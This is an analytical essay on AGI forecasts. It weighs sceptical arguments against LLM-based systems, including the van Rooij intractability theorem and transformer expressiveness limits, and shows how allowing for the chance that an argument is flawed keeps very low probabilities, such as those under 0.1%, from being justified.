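Van Rooij and colleagues infer that human-like AI in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely", and that systems which seem to be getting close are "decoys". If they are right, a forecaster could give a paradigm far less than a 1% chance of reaching AGI. The result would apply to every paradigm that learns from data, so it would count against LeCun's world models as much as against LLMs.

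Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the argument uses D in two senses. In the description of the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution from which a computer can generate examples quickly. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn all such distributions, which is close to something computer scientists already knew. It doesn't show that the distribution of human behaviour is hard to learn.

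Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would also show that this task is intractable, but neural networks have been doing it since 2012. The same argument would even show that no machine can practically learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

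Human behaviour has a lot of structure that the proof doesn't take into account. For instance, a record of people's chess moves has to follow the rules of chess. A learning method can exploit such structure if its built-in assumptions suit the data, as a convolutional network's assumptions suit photographs. Perhaps no set of assumptions is good enough for AGI, but nobody has proved that.

Van Rooij and colleagues might repair the proof by appealing to the generality of human thinking. With pen and paper, a person can carry out almost any algorithm, including ones whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know the method. Guerzhoy anticipates this argument and answers that learning becomes easier if the data include the person's working, and that deliberately removing the working makes the problem artificial, like predicting a coded message without the key. People may also mostly follow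 algorithms that somebody has already written down, in which case the training data might contain the code.

Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, though he says he hasn't proved the opposite. The objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the theorem. The main text of *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by van Rooij and Guest, repeats that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI, and doesn't discuss the objection.

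Even a repaired proof would not be enough for a forecast. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, but it gives no number of years for situations as complex as those people face. It requires only that a system imitate people better than chance, and a chatbot that answers in grammatical English is already much more human-like than a random string of characters. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that this advantage will vanish when situations are complex enough, but a forecaster would then need to know how complex, and the theorem can't establish that. The theorem is also about imitating people, while most definitions of AGI are about matching their performance, and a chess program can beat every human player without playing like any of them.

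In his later paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced people, who have human-level language. If producing such beings is intractable for any physical process, then either the standard conjectures about intractability are false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This counts against the broad claim that creating human-level minds is intractable, but not against the narrower claim that one can't learn human behaviour from examples, because evolution didn't learn from examples of human behaviour.

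### What a transformer can compute in one pass

There are sound theorems about the limits of transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces a token. Each layer processes all parts of the input in parallel, so the number of operations the model can do in sequence before producing that token doesn't grow with the length of the input.

This seems to put some simple problems out of reach. Imagine five differently coloured cups in a row and a written list of swaps, each giving two positions whose cups change places. The task is to give the final order of the cups. A person would go through the list and keep track of the order. A transformer that answers immediately has to process the whole list in, say, 100 layers, whether it has ten swaps or ten million.

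The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have shown that, in a single pass, a transformer can compute only what can be expressed in first-order logic with an added quantifier for "most". *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises this result, which assumes that numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input. Most specialists think that the problem of the cups cannot be expressed in this logic, though nobody has proved it.

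But few modern systems have to answer in one pass. In a chain of thought, the model writes down intermediate steps and reads them back before it answers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much these steps add depends on how many the model may take. If the number can grow as a fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, meaning those that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power of the input length. For the cups, the model writes out the new order after each swap. Each new order differs only slightly from the last, so a transformer with few layers can handle a list of swaps of any length.

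*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* describes a related result by Li and colleagues. They found that a transformer with fixed precision and a fixed number of layers can use a chain of thought to solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise require more and more layers. Researchers are still working out which tasks need a chain of thought, and *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) addresses this question.

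The single-pass result therefore rules out very little that matters to a forecaster. It would justify near-zero credence that a transformer could reach AGI if it had to do all its work without intermediate steps. But people couldn't do a professional's job under that restriction either, and few could even multiply two eight-digit numbers.

A similar mistake is possible with the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Bender and colleagues applied to language models in 2021. Guerzhoy takes it as a comparison with n-gram models, which choose each word based on a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram model can't add two arbitrary whole numbers. But addition is in P, so a transformer with a chain of thought can in principle add numbers of any length. The comparison may still be informative about how LLMs use language, but the n-gram model's limits don't apply to them.

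Optimists can misuse these results too. Transformers with a chain of thought can solve every problem in P in the sense that suitable settings of the network exist, but training may not find them, and the number of steps may be too large to run in practice. The result also assumes that the model carries out each step correctly. In the cups example, one wrong line ruins everything after it, so LeCun's argument about accumulating errors applies when a model uses a chain of thought to get around the single-pass limit.

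### Abilities that today's systems lack

Many sceptics point to things that people do easily and current AI does badly, rather than offering a proof. This may be their most persuasive argument. LeCun said in February that no robot can yet do what a cat can do. In April he told an audience at Brown that AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

The argument has three premises:

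1. Current systems lack a certain ability.
2. AGI requires that ability.
3. The paradigm will not supply it by the date of the forecast.

Sceptics usually put most of their effort into the first premise, and they are often right about it. The second depends on the definition of AGI. The third, which people often leave unstated, is the reason to think a present gap will last.

LeCun's wording shows how easy it is to slip between claims about current systems and claims about a whole paradigm. In February, according to Hindustan Times, he said that an agent must predict the consequences of its actions and that LLMs "cannot do this". In April, Brown University quoted him as saying that "almost none of those systems at the moment" can predict them. The April statement is about current products and allows for exceptions, so it can't establish the February claim, which covers everything the paradigm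 could become.

The gap in continual learning is that an LLM's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, whereas an employee gets better at a job over months. Developers compensate with notes, stored documents and longer inputs, which help the system remember facts but may not improve its skills much. Nothing in the definition of an LLM rules out further training on the job, but new training tends to damage old abilities, and it costs money. These are serious problems that may remain unsolved past 2030. A forecaster who thinks they will remain unsolved past 2040 should have a reason, such as a long run of well-funded attempts that made no progress.

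Data efficiency can mean how much data a system needs in training, or how many examples the trained system needs to learn something new. LLMs need an enormous amount of training text. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would take about 150,000 years to read 20 trillion words, far longer than the several thousand years 杨 estimates for reading all the training text. But a developer has to do that training only once, so a very inefficient learner could still become AGI. It matters more whether the finished system can learn something new from a few examples. LLMs often can when the new task resembles what they have seen, so the sceptic's best evidence would come from tasks that resemble nothing in the training data. Bouchard's definition of AGI includes this ability, so a weakness here matters more to that forecast than to one about routine office work.

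People who agree that LLMs lack physical understanding may still disagree about the remedy. 杨 mentions a paper in which Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind says that LLMs lack the creative leaps of human genius. Zahavy proposes that AI systems run simulations in virtual environments to acquire some physical intuition before they derive formulas or write code. LeCun wants to start again with a different kind of model. If an LLM with a simulator attached turned out to be enough, LeCun would have been right that LLMs lack physical understanding but wrong that the remedy requires a new paradigm.

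A paradigm's missing abilities are much better evidence that it won't reach AGI by a near deadline than that it never will. Each gap takes time to close, and developers may then discover others. LeCun reasoned this way at Brown, where he said that, at the very best, people might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path towards human intelligence, without having reached it. He added that for 70 years AI has always turned out harder than researchers expected. So he seems to give AGI by 2031 a very low probability by any route, including his own, for reasons that don't depend on AGI being impossible.

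Optimists make the opposite argument. They list things LLMs couldn't do a few years ago and can do now, and infer that the remaining gaps will close too. This inference also depends on a further premise, that the remaining gaps are of the same kind as the ones that have closed. But developers may have closed the easy gaps first, leaving harder ones.

### Ranking the arguments

The table ranks the five arguments by how much each should lower the estimated probability that LLM-based systems will reach AGI, from most to least. The order is a judgement, and the arguments in the middle are close.

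| Argument | What it supports | What a near-zero forecast for LLM-based systems would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Missing abilities | AGI is unlikely by a near deadline | A reason why the gaps will last until the date of the forecast |
| Accumulating errors | Long tasks fail unless uncaught errors become very rare | Evidence that they will stay too common |
| Amount of data | Text-only models probably can't learn enough about the physical world | Evidence that images, video and practice won't make up for it |
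| Single-pass limits | Transformers that answer immediately can't solve certain problems | A reason why intermediate steps don't help, though in principle they do |
| Intractability theorem | No fast method can learn every behaviour that a fast program can generate | A proof that human behaviour is among the hard cases |

This order is almost the reverse of a ranking by mathematical rigour. The informal argument at the top is about the systems that laboratories are building, while the two theorems come last because their conclusions are about something else. The order would change if the forecast were about a different kind of system. For text-only models working alone, the data argument would move to the top, and for a model that had to answer without intermediate steps, the single-pass limits would be enough by themselves to show that it could not reach AGI.

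None of these arguments justifies a forecast below 1% for LLM-based systems reaching AGI by 2040 without another premise, which could itself be wrong. The arguments also overlap, so a forecaster can't simply add them up. The data argument is largely an explanation of why LLMs lack physical understanding, so someone who has already lowered a forecast because of that missing ability should lower it only a little more, if at all, because of the data argument.

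## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

A forecaster who finds an argument against a paradigm convincing still has to decide how far to lower the probability that the paradigm will reach AGI. Even if the argument seems to prove that it can't, the probability should stay above zero, because the argument could be wrong.

### Exactly zero

Under Bayes's rule, a credence of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives zero credence to the claim that LLM-based systems will reach AGI, and then watches one do every job on an agreed list for a year. The forecaster would still have to consider fraud, a hoax or their own hallucination more likely than the system having reached AGI.

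The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 asked the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, the only exceptions are statements that logic can show to be false or true. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes Lindley's recommendation to give a little probability, perhaps one in a million, to the theory that the moon is made of green cheese, since otherwise even "an army of astronauts returning with samples" of the cheese would not change your mind.

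Ordinary evidence can't bring a forecaster down to zero either. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains this with the logarithm of the odds, which is infinite for a probability of 0 or 1. An observation that could have happened either way moves the logarithm by a finite amount, so nobody who starts with some doubt gets there in a finite number of steps. Someone who gives LLMs exactly zero can't have learned it from watching LLMs fail, however often they have failed. (Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty for a zero that turns out wrong.)

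Philosophers discuss a similar but controversial principle called regularity, which requires a rational person to give positive credence to everything possible. In *Regularity Reformulated*, Tang finds problems with several versions and proposes one that avoids most of them. Hájek (2012) rejects regularity as a requirement of rationality in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*

The best-known objection comes from infinite cases. Timothy Williamson (2007), in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?*, considers a fair coin that someone tosses for ever. Let p be the probability that every toss lands heads. The first toss has to land heads, which has a probability of ½, and then all the later ones do too. But the later tosses are an endless sequence just like the original one, so their probability of all landing heads is also p. Therefore

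p = ½ × p,

and only zero satisfies this equation. Yet nothing makes a run of heads impossible. Williamson's target was the hope of saving regularity with infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary fraction. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, maintains that earlier work had already refuted him, and philosophers were still debating regularity when Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, added to the literature.

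Forecasters of AI don't need to settle this dispute. The coin's probability falls to zero because each of infinitely many tosses halves it. A forecast that three referees will confirm AGI by the end of 2040 has two outcomes, and the referees will make a finite number of checks. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, remarks that infinite sequences of tosses don't come up in scientific practice, though he thinks some other zero-probability cases do. People who say that LLMs have no chance argue that LLMs lack something, and that argument doesn't involve infinity.

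Lindley's exception for logic matters more, because some arguments against paradigms are theorems. A proof that a transformer can't solve a certain problem in a single pass may justify assigning zero probability to its doing so. But a forecast about AGI also depends on premises about engineering, which logic can't prove.

A forecaster can obey Cromwell's rule just by replacing zero with one in a trillion, and Bouchard's 0.1% already obeys it. To work out how far above zero the forecast should be, the forecaster has to estimate the chance that the argument is wrong.

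### The formula for argument error

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, begin with a scientific report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is only the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the event in question. The argument is either sound or flawed, and X could happen in either case, so

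P(X) = P(X and sound) + P(X and flawed).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one of them times the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term, and writing a vertical bar for "given", we get

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed).

An argument is "flawed" here if it has a false premise, an unsuitable model or a calculation error. Flawed arguments often still reach true conclusions. If the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, P(X) is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the conclusion of an argument is that X is impossible, P(X | sound) is zero and all of P(X) comes from that possibility.

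Ord and colleagues point out that when P(X | sound) in the formula is extremely small, practically any value of P(X | flawed) is larger. Allowing for a mistake therefore tends to raise a very small estimate, even though a mistake could also have made the report's figure too high. Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates this with an election model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion. A bug in the model might conceivably be hiding an even safer lead, but if Alexander learned that the model was broken, he would return to his earlier estimate of about 50%. He adds that if a madman reported an angel's promise of the same odds, nobody would accept them on the grounds that the angel was equally likely to be too high or too low.

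The formula applies to near-certain forecasts in the same way. Suppose an optimist has an argument that AGI has a 99.9% chance of arriving within two years. If the argument is 90% likely to be sound, and the chance of AGI would be 40% if it is unsound, the overall chance is about 94%. The optimist's chance of being wrong rises from one in a thousand to about one in sixteen. A small chance of error hardly changes forecasts in the middle of the range. In an example from Ord and colleagues, the correction raises an estimate from 0.001% to 0.002%, but raises an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%.

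### What went wrong with the collider arguments

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people worried that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. The safety case drew on a 1999 paper that used natural collisions between cosmic rays to estimate that the probability of a disaster was below two in a billion per year of operation.

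The paper's argument for that figure has about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is over a million times the estimated risk.

The argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and the stars having survived so far. But if the laws of nature made planets prone to this kind of destruction, the only observers would be on planets that had escaped it, and they would see much the same evidence as we do. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

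So the corrected risk was lower than the original estimate. A flaw in an argument that was supposed to rule out an event doesn't always make the event more likely, which is why the formula needs P(X | flawed) as well as P(flawed).

The Large Hadron Collider raised a similar worry about black holes. In an online discussion that Alexander describes, some people put the probability of disaster as low as 1 in 10²⁵, because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions countless times without destroying anything. Alexander replied that an argument with a 99% chance of being sound can lower a probability by a factor of a hundred at most. The cosmic-ray argument had a gap, since black holes made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth while slower ones made by the collider stayed behind.

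The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap with a more careful case. They argued that such black holes would evaporate. One that didn't could be dangerous only if it also shed its electric charge quickly, which current physics makes unlikely. Even a black hole that did both would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or belong to a kind that would already have destroyed stars astronomers can see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the others fail.

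According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano nevertheless went too far in a talk at Oxford, where he spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If his argument had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the overall chance of disaster could be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 10⁻³⁶. The collider has since operated without destroying the Earth, but anyone who put the risk at one in a million would have expected that too.

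### How often arguments are flawed

Nobody has measured how often arguments about AI paradigms fail. Ord and colleagues collected some figures from other fields:

| What researchers counted | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Retractions among biomedical papers | 0.006% |
| Estimated retractions if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones | 0.1% to 1% |
| Wrong doses in hospital drug administration | 1% to 2% |
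| Flawed statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | 11% |
| Errors in audits of real-world spreadsheets | about 88% |

The figures measure different things. The larger ones overstate the risk of a wrong conclusion, because most of the mistakes in the two journals were rounding or copying errors, which rarely change the result. Retraction rates probably understate that risk, since a journal retracts a paper only if somebody notices a serious problem. Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of error in a single simple calculation.

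An argument also needs more than correct calculations. It needs an adequate background theory and a model that suits the problem. Since arithmetic doesn't depend on the other two,

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct).

If the theory, the model and the calculation each have a 95% chance of being right, the argument has a 14% chance of being flawed. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a flawed theory, as nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

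In arguments against AI paradigms, the calculation is usually the part least likely to be wrong. LeCun's figures for a child's visual data are about right, and his formula for how errors accumulate is correct. Both arguments are more likely to fail because of the model behind the calculation, for example if bytes are a poor measure of what a child learns or if a system catches most of its own mistakes. So rechecking the arithmetic does little to lower the chance that the argument is wrong.

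Alexander gives an extreme example of a good calculation with a bad model. A creationist calculated the chance of a living cell's 60,000 proteins coming together at random, and concluded that the odds were 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to 1 that God had created the cell. Alexander is willing to believe the arithmetic. But the model assumes the cell assembled at random in one go, which isn't how biologists think life developed.

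### A near-zero forecast worked through

Suppose a forecaster has an argument that LLM-based systems won't reach AGI by 2040. If it is sound, it leaves only a 0.01% chance that they will. The forecaster is 95% sure that it is sound and would give them a 20% chance if it weren't. Then

P(AGI) = 0.01% × 0.95 + 20% × 0.05 ≈ 0.01% + 1% ≈ 1%.

The forecast is about a hundred times the probability the argument gives, and making the argument more conclusive would barely lower it. Even if a sound argument left no chance of AGI, the total would still be 1%, because it comes mostly from the 5% chance that the argument is flawed. To report less than 0.1%, the forecaster would have to put the chance of a flaw below about 0.45%, or one in 220.

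The table keeps the argument's own figure of 0.01% and varies the other two numbers.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Forecast if AGI would have a 1% chance given a flaw | If 5% | If 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.015% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |

Forecasts below 0.1% appear in the table, mostly towards the top and the left. They require either great confidence in the argument or a belief that AGI would be very unlikely even if the argument is wrong.

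P(X | flawed) is the hardest number to estimate. A forecaster can imagine a trustworthy expert announcing that the argument contains a fatal mistake, without saying what it is, and ask what the forecast would be then. It shouldn't automatically be 50%, because LLM-based systems would still face other technical problems, and funding could still run out. It also depends on the kind of flaw. Finding that LLMs can learn something, contrary to the argument, should make AGI from LLMs seem more likely than it did before the argument, while an arithmetic error should only return the estimate to its earlier value.

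Bouchard puts the chance that AGI arrives by 2032 below 0.1% and is more than 95% confident in that judgement. If this confidence means that the reasoning has a 5% chance of being wrong, then by the formula the two figures are consistent only if the chance of AGI by 2032 is under 2% when the reasoning is wrong. That isn't absurd, given Bouchard's close deadline and demanding definition of AGI, but it needs its own defence because it doesn't follow from the claim that LLMs won't scale. If Bouchard were 99% confident, the limit would rise to 10%, which is easier to believe.

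Ord and colleagues also allow for doubt about this whole procedure by supposing a 90% chance that people should take reports' figures at face value. In the example above, giving 90% weight to the argument's own 0.01% and 10% weight to the corrected 1% produces about 0.11%. So even someone who thinks the correction is probably a mistake should end up with an estimate about eleven times the original.

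### Adding more arguments

If one argument isn't enough, the sceptic can look for others. Suppose there are three, each of which would rule out AGI from LLM-based systems if it were sound, and each of which has a 20% chance of failing. The forecaster again gives AGI a 20% chance if nothing rules it out. With one argument, the forecast is 20% × 20% = 4%. If the arguments fail independently, a second one brings it down to 0.8%, and with all three it is

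0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 20% = 0.16%.

That is an impressive result for three rather unreliable arguments, and I think it gives sceptics a reason to rely on several different arguments instead of one.

The calculation depends on independence, though. Suppose all three arguments share a premise that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, they all fail together and the forecast is 20%. If it is true, the forecast is 0.16% as before. So

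P(AGI) = 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.16% ≈ 2.1%.

Further arguments with the same premise would barely help, because even a hundred of them couldn't bring the forecast below 2%.

The arguments from data, from accumulating errors and from missing abilities probably share a premise. Applied to LLM-based systems, each holds only if developers don't make up for an LLM's weaknesses with images, practice, tools and better checking before the deadline. LeCun has also put forward all three. This doesn't count against any one of them, but someone who underestimates what further training can do in one argument will probably underestimate it in the others. Giddings and Mangano's arguments were more independent because they drew on different parts of physics, including observations of stars. A sceptic about LLMs would gain most from an argument that would still hold if developers proved much more resourceful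 than expected.

### When tiny probabilities are right

None of this means that tiny probabilities are always overconfident. If people couldn't estimate probabilities below one in a million, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge, they couldn't run lotteries. Alexander is happy to say that Bob has a one in a billion chance of winning a lottery with a billion players. Alexander may have misunderstood how the lottery works, and somebody may even have rigged it, but there is no more reason to think that they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else. P(X | flawed) is therefore about one in a billion as well, and it doesn't matter how likely a flaw is. (In a footnote, Alexander worries that the organisers might declare everyone a winner, which is probably likelier than one in a billion.)

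Alexander has also compared such cases to a dartboard. If half of the board is blue, only a superb player can claim a one in a million chance of hitting blue while aiming elsewhere, but even a terrible player can claim it if one millionth of the board is blue. Forecasters can easily misjudge the size of a target by counting possibilities, though. About 150 million Americans are eligible to be president, but the leading candidate's chance isn't therefore one in 150 million, because voters don't choose at random.

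A LessWrong user called komponisto objected to Alexander's essay on different grounds. The dispute went back to the case of Amanda Knox, an American student who was convicted of murder in Italy and cleared by the country's highest court in 2015. Komponisto had studied the case closely and put the probability of her guilt at about 0.1%, while other users gave 35% on average. Alexander doubted that anyone could judge a thousand such trials and be wrong only once. Komponisto answered that people were rejecting low probabilities because they worried about overconfidence in general, without evidence about the question itself.

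*The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a later LessWrong essay, sides with komponisto. Many of the users whose estimates averaged 35% admitted that they hadn't looked into the case thoroughly, so their number mostly reflected ignorance. The essay also criticises people who say they know little about a subject and so would be overconfident to go below 10%, when the right answer could still be one in a million.

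This criticism is fair when a forecaster uses the formula lazily. A forecaster can't set P(flawed) at 20% for every argument just to be modest. The error rates from other fields are only a starting point, and someone who has checked an argument premise by premise may have good reason to go lower. But experiments on overconfidence suggest caution about how much lower, as does the Brookhaven case, in which experts checked the argument carefully and still missed something.

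Ignorance can lead to a low probability as well as a high one. The same essay gives the example of two satellites that may be about to collide. Engineers with very poor measurements can calculate a tiny probability of collision because space is large and satellites are small. Commenters replied, reasonably, that this is the right answer for someone with no better data. But one engineer may say "99.9% safe" after precise tracking and another after hardly looking, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone. The same is true of a 0.1% forecast for LLMs, so it is always worth asking what the forecast is based on.

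### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, has made the best recent case for assigning tiny probabilities. He is writing about longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. One claim its supporters make about that future is the "time of perils" hypothesis. In the strong form that Thorstad attacks, the risk of existential catastrophe is 10% to 20% this century, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million years or more.

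Thorstad thinks this hypothesis is implausible and that nobody has offered enough evidence for it. He complains that longtermists, instead of offering more evidence, often say that the hypothesis must have at least some modest probability, such as 1%, and that 1% is enough when the stakes are astronomical. He calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit".

Thorstad's main objection is that anyone can use this gambit with any claim. He invents a "time of carols" hypothesis, on which everyone in the future will have to listen to endless Christmas carols while tied up, and says that he would readily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless strong claims about the distant future, and most of them exclude one another. Since their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, most must be tiny. A claim therefore needs an argument before it deserves even 1%. Thorstad adds that using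 the gambit repeatedly makes the combined probability very small, because each additional doubtful claim multiplies it by another small number.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes as an example, replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works and had used the 1% as an illustration. He also thinks the time of perils is far more credible than the time of carols. In a further comment, he argued that Thorstad can't treat his own starting probabilities as the default and demand extensive argument only from people who disagree.

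Thorstad is right that a probability needs reasons, and his complaint would apply to the 20% in the worked example if a forecaster had made it up. Chappell is right that very low probabilities need reasons too. Someone who has only said "I haven't seen enough evidence" hasn't yet justified "one in a million", which is a much more specific claim about the world.

### Is AGI from a heavily funded paradigm a small target?

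Bob's lottery ticket and the time of carols both have tiny probabilities before anyone offers an argument against them, and those probabilities stay tiny if the argument fails. A forecaster who wants to treat AGI from LLM-based systems the same way has to show that it would be just as improbable without the argument.

The number of alternatives doesn't show this. A billion people hold tickets in Bob's lottery, but there are only a handful of AI paradigms, and few of them have much support. The most likely alternative is that nobody builds AGI by the deadline. That might deserve half of the probability or more, as it would for many forecasters, but the rest is still a lot to divide among a few paradigms.

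The conditions in the claim also overlap, unlike the stages of the time of perils. A system has to do 90% of the jobs on a list of hundreds, but the jobs require many of the same abilities, so a system that can learn most of them can probably learn many of the rest. Someone who gave each job a 95% chance and multiplied the chances together would get a tiny number only because they treated the jobs as independent. A definition that adds unrelated requirements, such as assembling a car, does make AGI harder to reach.

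People are also working towards AGI, and investors have staked hundreds of billions of dollars on it, as LeCun complains. A commenter on Thorstad's post made a similar point about humanity's survival, which many people want and will work for, whereas nobody is working towards a future of compulsory carols. Effort doesn't guarantee success. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold by chemical means, and more money wouldn't have helped them, because chemistry can't do it. The sceptic argues that LLMs face a barrier of this kind. If that argument is flawed, there may be no barrier, and then the effort makes AGI much more likely.

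Finally, experts disagree about LLMs, but not about Bob's ticket. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example knows several capable researchers who have studied the same argument, reject it and give LLM-based systems a 20% chance. To stay below 0.1%, the forecaster must believe there is less than one chance in 220 that the researchers are right to reject it. That requires unusual confidence, since they have similar training and the same evidence. An estimate below 0.1% is easier to defend if the forecaster can point to a mistake in the researchers' reasoning or to something they haven't seen.

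The dissenters have to be well informed, as komponisto argued. The AAAI survey found that 24% of respondents did not call it unlikely that scaling current approaches would yield AGI, but it doesn't show how many of them had examined any particular argument. Their opinions may also not be independent. A hundred researchers who took their view from the same lecture add little to the lecturer's opinion, and researchers whose salaries depend on LLMs may have other reasons for optimism. These are good reasons to give the dissenters less weight, but they aren't enough to bring that weight below half a percent.

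Disagreement between experts should limit the optimists' confidence as much as the skeptics'. If one expert is 99.9% sure that LLM-based systems will reach AGI by 2040 and another is 99.9% sure that they won't, one of them has assigned a 0.1% chance to what will actually happen. An observer who knows nothing else about the two should expect half of such forecasts to be wrong. Feeling sure doesn't make either expert's forecast more credible than the other's, since both feel equally sure.

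A forecaster can give some paradigms a very low probability without being extremely certain of anything. One example is the claim that the first AGI will arrive by 2040 and consist entirely of hand-written symbolic rules. A forecaster might give a 5% chance that the arguments against this claim are wrong. But few people are still trying to build AGI this way, so even if the arguments failed, the chance of success by 2040 might be only 1%. The forecast would then be about 0.06%. To defend the same number for LLM-based systems with the same 5% chance of a flaw, a forecaster would have to explain why these systems too would have only a 1% chance if the argument against them failed, despite all the people and money now behind them.

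## Using the record of past forecasts and past paradigms

A forecaster has to partly guess both the chance that an argument is flawed and the chance of AGI if it is, but past forecasts and paradigms can help. Psychologists have measured how often people are wrong when they feel certain, and AI has a 70-year history of paradigms that people expected to reach human level.

### How often people are wrong when they feel certain

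*Knowing with Certainty*, published in 1977 by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, reports the classic experiments on overconfidence. In one, people read pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, picked the one that kills more Americans, and gave the odds that they were right. Their accuracy roughly matched their confidence up to odds of about 3 to 1, but hardly rose between there and 100 to 1, where they were right 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time.

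The overconfidence persisted in another version of the experiment, in which the psychologists first gave participants a 20-minute lecture on odds in case they had misunderstood them. The psychologists also asked 42 people whether they would bet money on the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better, and 39 said yes. Scott Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, cites experiments in which people who claimed a one-in-a-million chance of error were wrong about 5% of the time, or about 50,000 times as often as they claimed.

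Experts on politics have a similar but less extreme problem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock analysed 82,361 predictions by 284 experts in fields such as political science and economics. According to Leonard Mlodinow's review of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), about 15% of the events that the experts gave "little or no chance" happened, and about 27% of the sure things didn't. If the experts meant 5% by "little or no chance", such events happened three times as often as they expected.

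Tetlock's experts had little feedback and no reward for accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) studied volunteers who received feedback and were rewarded for accuracy. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope. Their average confidence closely matched their accuracy: they were 65.4% sure of their answers and right 63.3% of the time. But in 7.8% of the forecasts the volunteer claimed complete certainty, and only 84% of those came true. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true more often, 90% of the time.

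Extreme forecasts were least accurate when people made them early in a question's life, which should worry anyone who is nearly certain today about 2040. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, but people who rated themselves experts on a question were hardly better calibrated than those who didn't.

The 84% comes from a tournament that left out most of the questions on which near-certainty would have been reasonable. The American intelligence agency that ran it excluded events it thought less than 10% or more than 90% likely, because they were too easy to forecast. It would probably have kept a question about AGI from LLMs, even though a sceptic could call that question easy, because informed people give it very different probabilities.

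### Overconfidence that shows before the answer is known

In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each quantity they gave a 90% confidence interval, a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. He asked, for example, what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Readers could have given a range as wide as 0% to 100%, but Carlini (2025) reports in *AI forecasting retrospective* that they chose such narrow and scattered ranges for this question that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened.

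Carlini found overconfidence on every question, both among people who thought AGI was coming and among those who considered LLMs a fad. His test has the great advantage of being about AI. However, his readers are not a random sample, and a 90% interval is a much weaker claim than a probability of 0.1%. He also hadn't graded the answers, so the test doesn't show which group was further off.

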